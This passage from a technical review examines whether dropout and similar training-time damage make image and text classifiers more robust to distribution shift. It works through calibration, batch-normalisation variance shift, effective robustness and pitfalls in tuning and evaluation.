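On this dataset, changing the inner layers seems to help little on the new domain. Zhang and Bottou take this as support for their view that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing features. The result fits the protection account equally well, because a fixed network keeps all its features intact. Comparing fixed networks with and without heavy dropout on all four datasets would help distinguish the two accounts. If dropout still improved accuracy when the features couldn't change, protection would not be needed to explain the gain.

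A strong L2 penalty on the last layer alone would be another useful comparison. Zhang and Bottou describe heavy dropout during fine-tuning as similar to L2 regularisation, and the two should have much the same effect on a linear last layer when the features are of similar size. If the penalty worked as well as dropout, the random masks would be unnecessary.

### Where heavy dropout stops helping

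When Zhang and Bottou trained ResNet50 on VLCS from random weights, the best drop rate was about zero, and rates above 50 per cent reduced accuracy on both familiar and shifted data. Their explanation is that heavy dropout makes it hard for a network to create new features but doesn't stop it from combining existing ones. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which heavy dropout did much more harm with two copies of the label than with 200. However, VLCS is a small dataset for training a network of this size from scratch, so the experiment is more useful as an illustration than as a general test.

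The best drop rate also fell sharply on DomainNet, which has 586,000 images, almost half as many as ImageNet. Fine-tuning on it took 30,000 steps. The paper suggests that such long fine-tuning is more like training a new network, so the weights move too far for the near-linear approximation to hold.

A simpler explanation is that dropout helps less when there is more training data, as Wager and colleagues found with film reviews. Fine-tuning on a small random sample of DomainNet would help distinguish these explanations. If the best drop rate stayed low even for a short run on few images, neither explanation would be enough, and something about the images themselves would have to matter.

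Pre-training matters more than anything done afterwards. Zhang and Bottou compared two ResNet50s pre-trained on the same ImageNet images, one with a simple procedure and the other with extensive data augmentation.

| Pre-training of ResNet50 | Plain fine-tuning | Dropout of about 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| With many image alterations | 72.0 | 74.0 |

Better pre-training adds 2.0 points without dropout and 3.4 points with it. Dropout adds only 0.6 points to the network with simpler pre-training. In an earlier comparison, that network was fine-tuned with heavy dropout, weight averaging and a higher learning rate in the last layer, but on three of the four datasets it barely matched the better pre-trained network with plain fine-tuning.

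Zhang and Bottou conclude that fine-tuning can only use features already in the pre-trained network, and that pre-training on altered images produced a richer set of them. One alteration, random erasing, blanks out a rectangle of the image, so the better pre-trained network's advantage may come partly from earlier training on simulated damage. It might also come from altered photographs resembling paintings and sketches more than ordinary photographs do, much as Mintun and colleagues found for corruptions.

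The difference between 0.6 and 2.0 points fits the argument about redundant features but doesn't test it directly, because the only evidence that one network has richer features is that it performs better. A related criticism in the OpenReview assessment is that the paper uses "richer representations" as an explanation without defining the term quantitatively. Researchers could measure richness by deleting more and more of the final features at test time, retraining only the last layer on the rest, and recording how quickly accuracy falls. A network with many redundant features should lose accuracy slowly. Researchers could then check whether networks that do so before fine-tuning gain the most from dropout.

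Because of pre-training, the fourth domain may be familiar to the network even though it is absent from the fine-tuning data. When the test domain consists of photographs, ImageNet pre-training has already exposed the network to over a million of them, so the network needs to retain what it learned. Sketches are a harder test because they are less familiar to such a network. For networks pre-trained on images from all over the internet, it may be difficult to find any domain that is new.

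### Redundant features that are spurious

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that features found in the training data will help after a shift. Training data can show that a feature predicts the label in that data, but not that it will still do so after the shift. At the camera sites of Terra Incognita, for instance, the vegetation behind an animal might predict its species nearly as well as its markings do, but only while the camera stays in the same place. Heavy dropout encourages the classifier to use both the vegetation and the markings.

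The outcome depends on which features are reliable. Suppose one strong feature always equals the label in training, and three weaker ones each equal it 80 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes. Minimising squared loss without dropout gives all the weight to the strong feature. With dropout at q = 0.9, the strong feature gets a weight of 0.091 and each weaker one gets 0.051, so the three weaker features outweigh the strong one when they all disagree with it. If only two of them disagree with it, the prediction still matches the strong feature.

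If the strong feature becomes random in the new domain and the others do not change, the classifier trained without dropout is right half the time and the dropout-trained one about 75 per cent of the time. If the three weaker features become random instead, the classifier trained without dropout makes no mistakes, and the dropout-trained one is wrong 12.5 per cent of the time. Dropout therefore protects against losing the strongest feature but reduces accuracy when that feature is the reliable one. Higher drop rates make this reduction larger. In the earlier example with one reliable and two spurious features, the spurious pair had about 1.2 times the weight of the reliable one at q = 0.5, and it has about 1.5 times at q = 0.9.

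Fine-tuning on three domains at once gives some protection against features that predict the label in only one of them. A feature that equals the label in one domain and is random in the other two has a third of a reliable feature's overall correlation with the label, and heavy dropout gives it roughly a third of the weight. With one such feature per domain, their combined weight at q = 0.9 is 0.090, just below the reliable feature's 0.097, so they can't override it even if they all reverse. With two per domain, their combined weight is 0.175 against the reliable feature's 0.094, so they can override it if they all reverse.

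The benchmark results suggest that dropout usually did more good than harm on these four datasets. But each score covers a whole dataset and could hide a test domain in which dropout did harm. A more informative test would use images with a known spurious feature, such as the grass in pictures of cows, and measure how often the classifier relies on the grass at drop rates from 0 to 0.95.

### Language models

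Zhang and Bottou tested only image classifiers, another limitation the OpenReview assessment mentions. The idea behind their method is more general, and Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (September 2026), examined a related version for both images and text. Yunis trained groups of networks with various methods other than dropout, designed to make each network learn something the others had not, then compared them with ordinary ensembles, whose networks differ only by chance.

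On images, he confirmed Zhang and Bottou's 2023 result that joining the features of several separately trained networks gives much better accuracy on shifted data than training one large network, even one with more weights. Encouraging the networks to differ in which images they treated as similar gave a further substantial improvement. Forcing diversity by restricting how the weights could change did no better than relying on chance differences between the networks.

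Yunis then tried to improve ensembles of language models on shifted text. None of the variants that encouraged networks to find different similarities between examples beat ordinary ensembles. Penalising networks for making the same predictions made no significant difference, and neither did giving extra weight to particular words in training. In these experiments, deliberately seeking more varied features helped with images but not with text.

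This evidence is indirect, because dropout encourages redundancy within one network rather than differences between several. Still, it suggests that the gain on PACS or VLCS may not carry over to a language model. A direct test would fine-tune a language model on several kinds of text, such as news and film reviews, with drop rates up to 0.9 in its penultimate layer, and test it on another kind, such as legal documents. It should compare the results with plain fine-tuning and with a strong L2 penalty on the last layer, and also report accuracy on the kinds of text used for fine-tuning.

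## Ordinary dropout on shifted images and text

Most networks trained with dropout use a much lower rate than Zhang and Bottou did, and they use it from the start of training. *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* traces the fall in the usual rate from 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in the language model BERT and in vision transformers trained on ImageNet. Engineers used no dropout when they pre-trained vision transformers on JFT-300M, a much larger set of images. This is probably because larger training sets leave less overfitting to prevent. If dropout also helped with distribution shift, that would still be a reason to use it.

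The usual test for shifted images is ImageNet-C or its CIFAR counterpart, CIFAR-C. Both contain about fifteen types of corruption at five severity levels, in four groups: noise, blur, weather such as snow or fog, and digital changes such as JPEG compression. Dropout on hidden units simulates none of them, so they are all unmatched shifts.

### Dropout left on at test time

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that keeps dropout on after training. They ran each image through the network 128 times, with a new dropout mask each time, and averaged the probabilities. Averaging makes a prediction less confident if it depends on a few particular units. For example, if "dog" gets a probability of 0.95 under half the masks and 0.35 under the other half, the average is 0.65.

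They were mainly interested in calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident. The calibration error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. For example, suppose a classifier makes 600 predictions at 90 per cent confidence and gets 80 per cent right, and 400 at 60 per cent confidence and gets 55 per cent right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

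On ten equally common classes, a classifier that always gives each class a probability of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but useless. The Brier score rewards both calibration and informative predictions. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Lower is better for both calibration error and the Brier score.

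The table compares Monte Carlo dropout with a plain network, an ensemble of ten networks, and temperature scaling, which adjusts a plain network's overall confidence using held-out clean images. It gives the median and upper quartile of calibration error across all corrupted versions of each test set.

| Measure | Plain | Temperature scaling | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
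| CIFAR-10, calibration error, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, calibration error, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-10, Brier score, median | 0.425 | 0.392 | 0.349 | 0.299 |
| ImageNet, calibration error, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, calibration error, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| ImageNet, Brier score, median | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.667 |

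On CIFAR-10, dropout improves on the plain network in every row. On ImageNet, it more than halves the median calibration error but makes the Brier score slightly worse. The network's confidence matches its accuracy more closely, but its predictions are apparently less informative. It may well be less accurate too, but Ovadia and colleagues plot accuracy without giving the numbers. They write that ensembles and dropout outperform all other methods across corruptions, which the ImageNet Brier scores contradict. The results may differ between the two datasets because they tuned the drop rate only for CIFAR-10.

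Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the corruptions became more severe. Ensembles had the highest accuracy on corrupted images and the best calibration under severe corruption. Plain and dropout networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium or severe corruption, so the ensembles' size doesn't explain their advantage.

The experiment didn't include a network trained with dropout and then run without it, which is how engineers normally use dropout. It therefore can't separate the effect of training with masks from the effect of averaging over masks at test time.

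Ovadia and colleagues also tested a shift that is more like dropout. They trained networks to predict clicks on online advertisements from 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, then gave each categorical feature some probability of being replaced with a random value. Random replacement destroys individual features, as dropout on the inputs would, but it leaves a wrong value instead of a zero. Dropout improved the AUC on the shifted data, and it had a better Brier score than the ensemble when the replacement probability exceeded 60 per cent.

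### The conflict with batch normalisation

Turning dropout off at test time can itself cause a kind of shift inside the network. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each activation and divides by a standard deviation. During training it calculates both from the current batch, and keeps running averages of the mean and variance to use at test time.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*, show why the recorded variance is then wrong. Suppose an activation has mean c and variance v across images. Dropout leaves the mean unchanged but raises the variance to

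v + q/(1 − q) × (c² + v).

Batch normalisation records this larger variance, but the variance at test time is v. If c = 0 and q = 0.5, the recorded variance is twice the test-time variance. The layer therefore divides by a standard deviation 1.41 times too large, and its outputs are 71 per cent of the size that later layers received in training. These errors can grow through further layers.

The problem is smaller if a layer of weights lies between dropout and batch normalisation. Each unit in that layer sums many inputs, so the independent disturbances from dropout partly cancel, while any signal the inputs share accumulates. Wide layers benefit most. With c = 0, q = 0.5 and a correlation of 0.1 between inputs, the formula and measured weights in the paper imply that the true variance is about 55 per cent of the recorded one in a narrow DenseNet and 84 per cent in a Wide ResNet, both convolutional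 image classifiers. This fits the finding that dropout at q = 0.5 slightly reduced the Wide ResNet's error on CIFAR-10, from 3.97 to 3.81 per cent.

The DenseNet did much worse. The accuracies below are percentages on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images, averaged over five runs.

| Position of dropout at q = 0.5 | Accuracy | With corrected statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 77.42 | – |
| Directly before batch normalisation | 68.55 | 73.02 |
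| Before the layer of weights that leads to batch normalisation | 75.00 | 76.08 |
| After all batch normalisation | 76.51 | – |

Li and colleagues corrected the statistics by passing the training images through the trained network with dropout off and recording new means and variances, without changing any weights. When dropout came directly before batch normalisation, this recovered 4.47 of the 8.87 points of accuracy lost, so the wrong statistics caused about half the damage. Some of the remaining loss may occur because q = 0.5 is too much dropout for a network with only 0.8 million weights. Even when dropout comes after all the batch normalisation layers, that rate lowers accuracy by 0.9 points, whereas q = 0.1 in the same place raises it to 78.14 per cent.

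They didn't test corrupted images, but the conflict affects how to interpret tests on such images. Dropout may do poorly in them because of where the engineer put it, or because the statistics weren't corrected afterwards. But the conflict probably doesn't explain much of DAMP's advantage over dropout on ImageNet, because Trinh and colleagues used a drop rate of 0.05, which raises the variance of an activation with a mean of zero by only about 5 per cent. Li and colleagues found little loss even at q = 0.1.

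Monte Carlo dropout avoids the conflict because dropout stays on at test time, so the variance still matches the one recorded in training. Ovadia and colleagues applied dropout before nearly every layer of their image networks, which were ResNets and so would normally include batch normalisation. If they had turned dropout off at test time without correcting the statistics, those networks might have done worse.

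### Two masks that have to agree

In *Self-Knowledge Distillation via Dropout*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) trained masked versions of a network to agree with each other, whereas ordinary dropout trains each masked network to predict the correct label. They ran each image through the network once, up to the features just before the last layer, then applied two random masks to those features to get two predictions. Their loss is the usual one for the complete network plus a penalty on the difference between the two masked predictions. They did not use dropout at test time.

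With ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, dropout raised accuracy on clean images from 74.8 to 77.0 per cent, but average accuracy over fifteen types of corruption rose only from 47.5 to 48.3 per cent. Accuracy rose on nine of the corruptions by an average of 2.1 points, almost exactly the gain on clean images, so a generally better classifier could account for the improvement. It fell on the other six (three kinds of noise, glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) by an average of 1.2 points.

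This is evidence against the idea that random disturbance inside a network during training prepares it for disturbance in general. The masks remove high-level features, which may have little in common with adding static to an image. Dropout at an earlier layer might behave differently, although Lee and colleagues found that it improved clean accuracy less.

Calibration error also fell from 0.120 to 0.075, apparently on ordinary test images, without averaging over masks at test time. Ordinary dropout raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 75.4 per cent, but Lee and colleagues didn't report its results on corrupted images, so it is unclear whether dropout or the requirement that predictions agree causes the losses on noise.

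### Dropout in the first tenth of training

Dropout can improve accuracy on shifted images even when it stops long before training ends. In *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, a small vision transformer, ViT-T, reached 76.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet after 600 passes through the data without dropout, but only 71.5 per cent with dropout at q = 0.1 throughout. Vision transformers normally use a normalisation method that recalculates its statistics for each image, so batch normalisation didn't cause this drop. The network was too small to overfit such a large dataset, and dropout made the data harder to fit.

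Using dropout only at the beginning of training had the opposite effect. With a drop rate that started at 0.1 and fell to zero over the first 50 passes, accuracy rose to 76.7 per cent. Each training step follows a direction calculated from a batch of images, which differs somewhat from the best direction for the whole dataset. For about the first thousand steps, dropout made the two directions more similar, which is the proposed explanation for the gain. This effect would help a network fit its training data better and is unrelated to coping with missing parts.

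The table gives the percentage accuracy of ViT-T and Mixer-S, another small image classifier. The last row instead gives an error score, where lower is better.

| Test images | ViT-T | With early dropout | Mixer-S | With early dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 76.3 | 76.7 | 71.0 | 71.3 |
| Newly collected photographs | 63.7 | 65.0 | 56.8 | 58.2 |
| Artistic renditions | 36.3 | 37.3 | 35.4 | 35.9 |
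| Sketches | 24.2 | 24.7 | 23.0 | 23.5 |
| Photographs with altered textures | 12.3 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.5 |
| Photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them | 10.2 | 11.6 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| ImageNet-C (error score) | 65.4 | 64.2 | 67.7 | 66.3 |

Early dropout improves every robustness score, usually by a little more than clean accuracy. But the gains are small, and the robustness scores have no margins of error. The newly collected photographs, which are the most like the training data, show the largest accuracy gain for Mixer-S and the second-largest for ViT-T. This looks more like a slight improvement in general classification than special resistance to unfamiliar images.

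The comparison leaves out networks trained with dropout throughout. These networks are less accurate on clean images, but that doesn't show how much more accuracy they would lose on sketches or corrupted photographs. On clean images, ViT-T trained with dropout throughout scored 4.8 points below the plain network. If the gap were only 2 points on shifted images, dropout would have reduced the accuracy lost to the shift, but it still wouldn't be worth using because the plain network would be more accurate on both.

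### Choosing what to drop

An engineer who expects a particular kind of shift can drop the features most likely to mislead the network. *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) targets texture because convolutional networks often depend on it more than on shape. For instance, they tend to classify a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant.

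Their method drops units whose input looks like its surroundings. A patch of plain sky or fur resembles the patches next to it, while a patch containing the edge of an ear does not. From these similarities, the program estimates each patch's self-information, I, which is higher for patches that would be surprising given their neighbours. The chance that a draw selects the corresponding unit for deletion is proportional to

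exp(−I/T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 0.3, the value in the corruption tests, a patch whose self-information is lower by 1 is about 28 times as likely to be selected. At a very high temperature, all units are equally likely, and the method becomes ordinary dropout. After this training, Shi and colleagues turn the dropping off and fine-tune the network on clean images, partly to correct the batch normalisation statistics.

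They tested the method on Caltech-256, a set of photographs of 257 kinds of object. The table compares their results with those for self-distillation with dropout. Each figure is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a network without the method.

| Test images | Self-distillation with dropout | Informative Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| Gaussian noise | −1.2 | +3.2 |
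| Shot noise | −1.0 | +4.0 |
| Impulse noise | −1.7 | +3.0 |
| Defocus blur | +2.1 | −3.5 |
| Motion blur | +1.8 | −3.0 |
| Zoom blur | +2.8 | −4.4 |
| Snow | +2.2 | +3.3 |
| Frost | +1.5 | +2.7 |
| Fog | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| Brightness | +2.2 | +0.5 |
| Contrast | +3.0 | −1.6 |
| Elastic distortion | +1.3 | −2.0 |
| Pixelation | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| JPEG compression | −1.2 | +0.7 |

The two methods have opposite effects on ten of these fourteen corruptions, even though both are forms of dropout. The sizes aren't directly comparable, because the datasets differ and the severity may too. (The Informative Dropout paper gives the severity as the lowest level in one place and the highest in another, and the fairly high accuracies fit the lowest better.)

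Informative Dropout mostly made networks more resistant to noise and less resistant to blur. This pattern largely makes sense. Noise hides fine texture but leaves an object's outline visible, so a network that relies on shape performs better. Blur smears the outline itself, and Shi and colleagues explain the losses the same way. Across all eighteen corruptions they tested, performance improved on twelve and got worse on six, with an average gain of only 0.4 points.

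A linear classifier with two features, shape and texture, illustrates this exchange. Suppose both features equal the label in every training example, and training drops texture with probability 0.5 but shape with only 0.1. Minimising squared loss gives shape a weight of 0.82 and texture a weight of 0.09. The classifier is therefore still right if texture reverses in the new data, but wrong every time if shape does. The designer can't learn from the training data which feature will reverse, and so has to guess the shift when choosing what to drop.

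Informative Dropout helped most on sketches. Shi and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on three domains at a time from PACS, which includes photographs and sketches of the same subjects. When sketches were left out of training, Informative Dropout raised accuracy on them from 70.2 to 76.4 per cent. When each of the other three domains was left out instead, the gain was between 0.1 and 2.4 points. Informative Dropout also raised accuracy on sketches when the model was trained on photographs alone, but the gain is 6.1 points in one of the paper's tables and 14.8 in another.

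As Shi and colleagues increased the emphasis on shape, accuracy on art, cartoons and sketches rose and then fell, and the best amount was different for each. An engineer therefore has to guess both whether to suppress texture and how much.

Only one experiment in the Informative Dropout paper directly compared random dropping with chosen dropping, and it didn't use corrupted images. A network trained on a varied set of objects had to tell five new bird species apart after seeing one labelled picture of each. It was 35.2 per cent accurate without dropout, 35.5 with ordinary dropout, and 37.9 with Informative Dropout at its best temperature. Similar tests in the paper have margins of error of about 0.9 points, so ordinary dropout made no clear difference.

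Cutout instead blanks out a square of the image. Neighbouring pixels are usually so similar that a network can do without a few scattered ones, but a large enough square can hide an elephant's whole head. *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* describes Cutout and its relatives, hide-and-seek and random erasing, as dropout applied only to the input. The square's position is random, but its shape reflects a guess that something will block part of the view. An animal partly hidden behind a tree is therefore close to a matched shift. It is less obvious why Cutout would help with noise over the whole picture, since the visible part of each training image stays intact.

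CutMix, a successor to Cutout, replaces part of an image with a patch from another image. ViT-T and Mixer-S already used CutMix in training, so the gains from early dropout added to those from hiding parts of images.

### Text

Ovadia and colleagues also ran a test on text, using messages from twenty online discussion groups. They trained a small recurrent network, which reads words in sequence, to identify which of ten groups a message came from. They then gave it messages from the other ten groups and sentences from an unrelated collection.

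None of the network's ten possible answers is correct for these new texts, so the test only measures whether the network becomes less confident. With Monte Carlo dropout at q = 0.1, the network's uncertainty separated familiar from unfamiliar text more clearly than without dropout, and ensembles did better still. Dropout on the last layer alone did worse than no dropout, giving more wrong answers with high confidence.

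They found a similar ranking when a network trained on the DNA of ten kinds of bacteria was given sequences from sixty others. Ensembles were best, and Monte Carlo dropout at q = 0.2 beat the plain network. Even with the ensemble, fewer than 65 per cent of predictions made with at least 90 per cent confidence were correct, counting every prediction on an unknown bacterium as wrong.

Recognising unfamiliar text is useful because a program can then pass it to a person. But this is different from understanding the text correctly, which a language model trained on news should do when it is used on legal documents. These experiments also used small networks trained for one task, so they are weak evidence about large language models.

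The image results suggest caution about using dropout to pre-train such models. A model trained on each passage only once or twice has little opportunity to memorise it, so dropout throughout training may mainly make it underfit, as it did with ViT-T. Early dropout might avoid this, but *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* tested only image models and lists language among the areas that need further research.

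To test this directly, researchers could pre-train three copies of a language model on the same text, one without dropout, one with q = 0.1 throughout, and one with dropout only at the start. They would then measure how well each copy predicts new text from the training sources and from a source left out of training, such as medical records. They should repeat the comparison with much less training text, because dropout's effect may depend on how many times the model trains on the same passages.

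## Other explanations for a measured gain

When a network trained with simulated damage does better on shifted data, it hasn't necessarily become more robust to shift in general. The test damage may resemble the training damage, or the network may be better on all data, shifted or not. The experimenters may have tuned it more carefully than the network they compared it with, or had a lucky training run. They may also have tested it on only one shift, where it happens to do well. Experimenters can check for each of these, but few of the experiments described so far include all the checks.

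### Test damage that resembles the training damage

A corruption left out of training can still resemble the alterations used in training, as in the earlier example of motion blur. Mintun and colleagues measured how closely training alterations resemble a test corruption.

1. Take a classifier trained in the ordinary way, and use the activations of its last hidden layer as a description of each image.
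2. Apply an alteration to 100 images and average the changes in their descriptions. This average describes the alteration itself.
3. Describe the test corruption in the same way, averaging over 100 random versions of it.
4. Draw 100,000 random alterations from the training procedure and find the one closest to the test corruption.

The distance from the test damage to the closest training alteration predicts errors better than the distance to the average training alteration. In one experiment, networks trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur had low error on impulse noise until its share of the training mixture was almost zero. A training procedure that only occasionally produces something like the test damage can therefore prepare a network for it.

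The harder test uses ten corruptions that are far from those in ImageNet-C, selected from 30 new ones. The severities were set so that both sets would be about equally difficult for an ordinary ResNet50. The figures are error rates in per cent.

| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
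| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, loses seven eighths of its gain on the new corruptions. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, keeps more than half. Five other networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation do no worse on average on the new corruptions than on the old ones, so the new set isn't simply harder.

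The new set isn't a perfect control either. One of its ten corruptions is a noise that resembles impulse noise, although the distance measure places them far apart. With both that noise and a checkerboard pattern removed, the error is 57.2 per cent for Patch Gaussian and 57.4 per cent for ordinary training, so Patch Gaussian's remaining gain nearly disappears.

Resemblance probably doesn't explain DAMP's advantage over dropout, which was almost as large on the dissimilar corruptions as on ImageNet-C. Sensor dropout hasn't been tested in a comparable way, but Kurosawa's recordings would make that possible. Zeroing a channel changes the input, so the distance between a zeroed channel and one with added noise can be measured. That distance can't be measured directly for dropout on hidden units, which changes the network instead of the input.

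### A network that is better on all data

As noted in the discussion of heavy dropout, accuracy on familiar and shifted data usually rises together. Effective robustness is the part of a network's accuracy on shifted data that this trend doesn't explain:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy predicted by the trend.

Andreassen and colleagues find the trend using a large collection of ordinary networks. They convert each accuracy a to log(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, and then fit a straight line.

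Suppose ordinary networks that get 70 per cent accuracy on photographs get 50 per cent on sketches, and those that get 90 per cent on photographs get 75 per cent on sketches. A line fitted to the logits of these accuracies predicts 60.8 per cent on sketches for a network that gets 80 per cent on photographs, and 63.3 per cent for one that gets 82.

Suppose dropout raises a network's accuracy from 80 to 82 per cent on photographs, and from 60.8 to 63.8 per cent on sketches. The trend accounts for 2.5 of the 3 points gained on sketches, which leaves an effective robustness of 0.5 points. A third network, with 78 per cent on photographs and 61 per cent on sketches, would have an effective robustness of 2.6 points despite classifying fewer sketches correctly than the dropout-trained network. An engineer who only cares about sketches should still choose the dropout-trained network.

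Andreassen and colleagues describe effective robustness above 1 point as exceedingly rare. In an earlier survey of 204 ImageNet networks, only a handful had any, and most of those had been pre-trained on much larger datasets.

The trend can explain the gain from randomly erasing rectangles in training images. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) tested this method on photographs of clothing, using mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. Random erasing raised the score from 77.6 to 78.9 on familiar photographs and from 55.1 to 56.4 on average across eight shifted sets, a gain of 1.3 points in both cases. On heavily covered clothing, the shift most like erasing, the gain was 1.4 points. Redrawing training images in the style of paintings, which doesn't imitate covered clothing, raised the score on that shift by 2.0 points.

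Andreassen and colleagues found that networks trained from random weights stayed close to the trend throughout training. Pre-trained networks rose above it during fine-tuning, then lost most or all of this advantage while their accuracy on both kinds of data was still improving. Zhang and Bottou's heavy dropout might therefore produce effective robustness partly by leaving the network at an earlier stage of fine-tuning. That wouldn't easily explain the network's higher accuracy on the new domain, since stopping early would normally lower that accuracy too. One could check by saving the plain network at intervals during fine-tuning and comparing the dropout-trained network with the saved version that is equally accurate on familiar images.

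The trend can also fail, so that a classifier with higher accuracy on familiar data does much worse after a shift. In Colored MNIST, a version of MNIST with colour added as a spurious feature, colour matches the label for 90 per cent of images in one training domain and 80 per cent in another, but only 10 per cent in the test domain. The digit's shape matches the label 75 per cent of the time in every domain. A classifier that uses only colour is therefore 85 per cent accurate in training and 10 per cent accurate in the test, while one that uses only shape is 75 per cent accurate in both.

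This happened to all nine methods tested on these digits in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). With settings chosen by accuracy on the training domains, every method scored between 10.0 and 10.5 per cent on the reversed domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports the same failure, but a much smaller gap between domains when the training data also include a domain with reversed colours.

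### Unequal tuning

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mainly wanted to know whether methods designed for new domains beat plain training. They built DomainBed, a common testbed with seven datasets, including PACS and the other three that Zhang and Bottou used. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total.

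The table gives the average percentage accuracy on the domain left out of training.

| Data used to choose the settings | Plain training | Best of eight other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| Held-out images from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.4 |

No method beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average. Plain training also beat the best previously published results on several datasets, scoring 85.7 per cent on PACS against 84.5. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, image augmentation and careful tuning explain these results, and note that the same changes might also improve other methods.

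All the methods in DomainBed could use dropout before the last layer, with the dropout rate q chosen at random from 0, 0.1 and 0.5, so its "plain training" may include some dropout. The study doesn't show how much dropout helped, but this baseline is a fairer comparison for a new form of dropout than a network trained without any.

The choice of validation data can affect accuracy more than the training method does. On Terra Incognita, choosing the settings with images from the test domain raised the accuracy of plain training from 47.2 to 52.7 per cent. This gain of 5.5 points is nearly twice the 2.9 points that heavy dropout gained on the same dataset.

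Even useless settings can produce an apparent gain if researchers try enough of them and report the best test score. If all settings are equally good and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 will be about 1.9 points above average, and the best of five about 1.2. A new method tried with 20 settings would then beat a baseline tried with five by about 0.7 points on average. To prevent this, researchers can try the same number of settings for both methods and choose among them without using the test images.

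Papers still differ in how they choose settings. *Moment Alignment* (2025) tries only five combinations of settings for each method because time and computing resources were limited. For its main results, it chooses among them using data from the test domain, and an appendix gives results chosen without that data. The paper justifies this by saying that engineers would normally check a model on some data from the new domain before using it. This is reasonable, but such a test no longer measures how well a method copes with an unseen shift. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) raises the related concern that, in DomainBed itself, pre-training may already have given the network information about the test domain.

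More recent results also favour well-tuned plain training. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites ERM++, an improved version of plain training whose additional tuning was enough to beat all recent leading methods on DomainBed.

Gupta and Sethi (2026), in *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*, re-examined a method that multiplies a network's features by learned numbers during training but not at test time. Its average accuracy across PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita was 1.61 points below that of plain training. When they ran the method's training program with its added loss terms switched off and the multipliers fixed, accuracy was still about 1.7 points below plain training, so the loss terms and the learning of the multipliers had practically no effect on the average.

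The training program differed from plain training in incidental ways, such as updating the batch normalisation statistics six times per step instead of once. Details like this can cause a gain or a loss. DAMP runs parts of each batch separately, so its closest control would be the same program with the noise set to zero.

Copying a baseline from another paper is even less reliable. Plain training scores 83.8 per cent on PACS in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), 85.7 in DomainBed, 85.9 in Gupta and Sethi's study, and 87.3 with Zhang and Bottou's ResNet50. Pre-training and other details differ between these studies. The best method in the first paper scores 87.3 per cent, which is 3.5 points above that paper's own baseline but equal to Zhang and Bottou's.

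### Luck in the training run

Variation between training runs can produce a small apparent gain by chance. Suppose a method has no effect, scores have a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, and researchers train the network n times with the method and n times without it. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of √(2/n) points, which gives the following chances of an apparent gain:

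| Runs per version | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of a gain of at least 1 point | Chance of a gain of at least 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 24% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 11% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 0.50 | 2% | less than 0.01% |

A standard deviation of 1 point is realistic for a dataset like PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report a standard error of 0.5 for plain training on PACS over three repetitions, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9. Accuracy on a single domain varies more. At one camera site in Terra Incognita, the standard error was 1.8, which implies a standard deviation of about 3. With a standard deviation of 3 and three runs of each version, a method with no effect would appear to gain 2 points or more about a fifth of the time.

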